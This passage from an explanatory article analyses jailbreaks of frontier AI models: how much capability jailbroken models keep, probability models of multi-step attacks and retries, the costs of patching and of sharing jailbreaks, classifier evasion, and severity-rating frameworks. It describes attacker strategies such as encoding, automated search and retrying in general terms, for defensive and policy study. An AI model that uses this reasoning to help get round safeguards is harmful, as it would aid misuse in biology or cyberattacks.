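The jailbroken model's accuracy is measured only on the questions it answered, so refusals do not lower it. On the school maths problems, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 93.9% without restrictions. The most damaging jailbreak cut that score by 91%, to about 8%. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, and how often a jailbreak worked did not predict how much accuracy the model lost. Two jailbreaks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time, but across all the attacks its accuracy fell by up to 26%. Haiku's baseline score came from similar problems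 about unicorns and potions, so odd wording alone does not explain the loss.

A year later, the Anthropic paper *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported much smaller losses in stronger models. The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from bounty participants and government testers, to five Claude models. They tested the models on five sets of harmless biology and science questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7%.

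| Test | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (hard science) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| WMDP Bio (biosecurity knowledge) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios (genetic engineering) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

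Most of Opus 4.6's average loss comes from the last test, and without it the average would be about 3.5%. Scores on that test move in steps of three percentage points, which suggests it has only 33 questions, so the loss there is also the least precise.

A jailbreak's value to an attacker depends on how well the model still performs afterward. Although jailbreaking Opus 4.6 reduced its performance, it still did better on every test than Haiku 4.5 or the mid-range Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

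### Whether the two studies conflict

Two studies reach conflicting general conclusions about whether more capable models have a smaller jailbreak tax, the loss in performance caused by a jailbreak. Nikolić and colleagues found that larger Llama models had about the same tax as smaller ones and concluded that capability does not reduce it. Zhu and colleagues found that greater capability does reduce it. The studies tested no model in common, so both sets of measurements can be right.

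The two studies used different kinds of jailbreaks. The highest taxes in the earlier study came from attacks in which another AI model rewrote the request. That model was told to leave the question itself unchanged, but a rewrite can still distract from the question or distort it, and a more capable target may not be able to recover what was lost. Most of the later study's jailbreaks encoded the request, which preserves all the information, so a model that is better at decoding can answer better. When Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from three models, success at decoding correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.79).

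They also helped the attacker by trying ten ways of asking for the answer for each jailbreak and test and keeping the best score, as a patient attacker would. Using one fixed way would have lowered the scores by several percentage points for most jailbreaks.

The newer result is the better guide to today's strongest models, although it covers only one company's models. Anthropic had no commercial reason to find that its jailbroken models work well. The researchers advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks worsening a model's answers when they argue that the model is safe to release.

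Longer tasks may be an exception. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues ran a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training as an agent on biology research tasks. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40%, but the losses ranged from under 2% to 76%. An attacker who can choose will use one of the least damaging, so the average overstates the protection. But the agents often dropped the disguise partway through. A monitor would probably have noticed this, so the test may understate the difficulty of a real attack.

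A jailbreak also has to get past the classifiers, and most of the 28 did not. The attacks that beat Anthropic's first-generation classifiers also made the model much less capable, which gave the defender some protection even after a successful attack. Zhu and colleagues, however, found that a jailbreak from an expensive automated search evaded Anthropic's newer classifiers on at least 92% of 25 harmful biology requests and reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%.

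### How many steps the answers cover

A simpler version of the multi-step model that Sharma and colleagues use shows how quickly gaps in coverage add up. Suppose a jailbreak has a 60% chance of producing a full answer for each step, the attacker needs ten steps, and anything less than a full answer is useless. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten is

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%

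The best participant in Anthropic's private trial got full answers to six of the ten questions. That is different from a 60% chance of getting each answer, because the participant had six particular answers. Someone who needed all ten would have needed another source for the remaining four.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that partial answers are useless. Sharma and colleagues assume that an attacker has a 95% chance of completing a step with a full answer and a 50% chance with half the detail. Under those assumptions, an attacker who gets full answers 60% of the time and half answers otherwise completes all ten steps about 7% of the time.

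Independence matters even more. In each row below, the average chance of a full answer is still 60%.

| How the chances vary | Chance of ten full answers |
|---|---|
| Every step has an independent 60% chance | 0.6% |
| Five easy steps at 90%, five hard ones at 30% | 0.14% |
| The jailbreak is equally likely to be strong (90% on every step) or weak (30% on every step) | 17% |
| The jailbreak works on every step or on none | 60% |

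Some questions in Anthropic's private trial were much harder to get answered than others, and hard steps like these become bottlenecks for an attacker. But jailbreaks also vary in strength, and a strong one works across all the steps. Attackers search for a universal jailbreak so that they don't have to get lucky separately on each of ten steps. Once they have one, multiplying the chances of success at each step as if they were independent probably understates the danger.

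Retries also help the attacker. If each try at a step has an independent 60% chance of producing a full answer, and the attacker can recognise one, two tries per step raise the chance of getting full answers to all ten steps from 0.6% to 17%. Three tries raise it to 52%, and five raise it to 90%.

When one try at a question fails, further tries at it tend to fail too. With five tries each, UK AISI's reused attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 85.3% of criminal requests. If the tries had been independent, it would have succeeded on 99.8%. For a task of ten such requests, this lowers the chance of getting every answer from 98% to 20%.

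The attacker also has to work out which of the model's answers is correct. A novice with five different procedures for one chemical step may have to test each in a laboratory, which is expensive and dangerous. In cyberattacks the attacker can often check immediately, because the code either breaks into the target or fails. Anthropic's draft severity scale accounts for this by giving a jailbreak a lower score for capability gain if an expert has to sort the good outputs from the bad.

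A trained attacker needs fewer answers. Someone who already knows four of the ten steps and has a 60% chance of getting each of the other six has a 4.7% chance of success, compared with 0.6% for someone who needs all ten.

The jailbreak tax also compounds over a long task. If a jailbreak cuts the chance of success at each step by 7.7%, the average loss for Opus 4.6, the chance of completing ten independent steps falls by 55%. A 33.1% cut, as for Haiku 4.5, reduces it by 98%, and a 2% cut reduces it by 18%. These figures are only a rough guide, since test scores don't directly measure success in a laboratory, but they suggest that a loss too small to matter for one question can still hinder a long project.

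### How long the jailbreak lasts

An attacker can spread the cost of finding a jailbreak over many more requests if it works for a year than if the developer blocks it the next day. Patching therefore raises the cost per use. Sharing a jailbreak lowers that cost, but also makes the jailbreak easier for the developer to notice.

In an invented example, finding a jailbreak costs $12,000. Each person who has it sends 20 requests a day, and each request costs $1.

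| People using it | Days until the patch | Requests answered | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1,200 | $11 |
| 1 | 3 | 60 | $201 |
| 50 | 60 | 60,000 | $1.20 |
| 50 | 3 | 3,000 | $5 |

Suppose the jailbreak lasts 60 days if kept secret but only three days if fifty people share it. Sharing still cuts the cost per request from $11 to $5. The developer would have to patch it within about 29 hours, one-fiftieth of the 60 days, to cancel that saving.

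Sharing the jailbreak gives the group 3,000 answers but reduces the finder's own from 1,200 to 60, so a finder who wants the answers will keep the jailbreak secret. A finder who wants money can recover the $12,000 by selling it to the other 49 people for about $245 each.

Patching a jailbreak does not undo the answers the model has already given. An attacker who sent all 1,200 requests on the first day would still pay $11 per request if the jailbreak stopped working the next morning, although sending that many at once could get the account suspended. Quick patching should therefore protect better against attackers who need the model's help for weeks, such as people running a long hacking operation, than against someone with a fixed list of questions.

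After a patch, an attacker may not have to repeat all the work of discovery either. Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt an old strategy to the launch version of Fable 5's safeguards, and an attacker in that position can adapt what they have instead of starting a new search. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, explains that this keeps happening because a classifier learns only an approximate boundary between harmful and harmless requests, which better data can sharpen but never make perfect.

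Few times from disclosure to fix have been published. In the clearest case, a bypass of Fable 5 reported by Amazon researchers, Anthropic announced a new classifier 18 days after suspending the model. The model's return also depended on the government lifting its order, so the 18 days are not a clean measure of repair time. They also don't measure how long attackers could use the bypass, because outsiders couldn't reach the model during that period. Confirming a fix can also be difficult, as UK AISI found with GPT-5.5.

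A developer must learn of a jailbreak before it can start work on a patch. In the invented example, each day of delay gives fifty users another 1,000 answers. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, co-written by FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, argues that developers must give outside researchers effective channels for reporting what they find.

### The Frontier Model Forum's rating framework

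Discovery cost alone is a poor guide to which jailbreaks developers should fix first. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released the first version of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which is meant to give developers a common way to measure the severity of bypasses of a model's cybersecurity safeguards, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. The framework does not cover biological or chemical weapons, the subject of most discovery-cost tests. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then, Tom's Hardware reports.

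Assessors give a jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3. The first two measure severity and the others likelihood.

| Score | What earns a 0 | What earns a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | Attacks about as capable as those of a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and cannot be adapted | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
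| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes very heavy spending on model access, privileged access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

The harder a jailbreak is to find, the lower its score. According to Tom's Hardware, the two ends of the discovery scale are defined in words rather than hours or dollars, which leaves room for disagreement. For example, the automated search that beat Anthropic's classifiers cost only $330 in queries but needed specialised software. One assessor might give it a 0 because of the software, while another might give it a 2 because of the low cost.

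The discovery score can also change when the effort needed to find the jailbreak does not. A technique that took a specialist six months to find would score 0 while it stayed secret and 3 once someone published it. The score therefore measures how hard the jailbreak is for the next attacker to obtain. This is more useful for deciding what to patch, but it doesn't show how much work the first finder did.

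### Why capability gain limits the total

The Forum adds the severity and likelihood scores to reach a final rating from low to critical. Addition alone could rank a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new above one that gives a large capability gain. For example, a jailbreak that scores 0 for capability gain and 3 for each of the other three criteria would total 9 out of 12. One that scores 3 for capability gain, 1 for scope, 1 for deployment and 0 for discovery would total 5.

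To prevent this, the Forum uses capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest of the rating, so A's easy discovery cannot make up for its lack of gain, and B's difficulty cannot reduce its rating to trivial. The ceiling has the same effect as v in the formula for an attacker's gain, where more requests and easier access add nothing if v is zero. Tom's Hardware gives the example of flooding a website with traffic until it fails. Attackers can already buy that service on the black market, so a jailbreak that only provides it scores 0. The Forum adds that a jailbreak with a score of 0 can still be harmful and that developers should deal with it through their ordinary policies.

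The ceiling also depends on whether the attacker could use a weaker model instead. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports a cost of $58 for finding a jailbreak of Grok 4.5. If that jailbreak helps with a task as much as a jailbreak of Fable 5 would, the Fable 5 jailbreak adds little for that task.

A jailbreak's score can fall even if the jailbreak stays the same, because the score depends on what else is available. Anthropic's July draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The hypothetical example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw at that time, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have had a high capability gain. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

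### Objections and alternatives

The Forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so companies whose products would be rated help set the rating scale. Tom's Hardware calls the framework "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's July draft but could not confirm that Anthropic had shaped it. A company that assesses jailbreaks of its own models has an interest in finding that other tools offer the same help, which is what Anthropic argued about the Amazon bypass. In June, CNAS called for the US government to collect reports of new jailbreaks and assess their severity itself, which would reduce this conflict of interest.

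The capability scale is also ambiguous for weak models. A score of 0 means the jailbroken model helps no more than existing tools do, while a 3 means it helps as much as the same model without safeguards. A jailbreak that fully unlocks a weak model could meet both descriptions. The model's limited ability suggests a 0, but an assessor who looked only at the lack of a jailbreak tax (the loss of capability a jailbreak can cause) might choose a 3.

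Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a response to Anthropic's proposal, draws lessons from two decades of scoring software flaws. CVSS, the standard severity score that the Forum's framework resembles, describes how bad a flaw could be. A separate system, EPSS, uses data on past attacks to estimate how likely someone is to exploit a flaw soon. The Forum bases its likelihood scores on how easy a jailbreak looks, not on records of attackers using similar ones.

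A rival formula from 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, leaves out both effort and capability gain. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score is

score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × subjects + 0.30 × fidelity)

The first three terms in 0DIN's score are the shares of companies, models and subjects on which the jailbreak works, and fidelity measures the quality of the output. A jailbreak that affects three of five companies, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95 out of 10. The score rises with reach across the industry, which the Forum's scope score does not measure. But a jailbreak that got every model to repeat freely available information could score 10 with 0DIN and still provide no capability gain under the Forum's framework.

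None of the Forum's four scores covers how long a jailbreak will last. Under Anthropic's draft, assessors could raise the severity level if the developer had no prospect of a fix. Without a similar rule, a jailbreak that the developer can block in three days could receive the same rating as one that will take 60 days to block, although the second gives each user twenty times as many answers.
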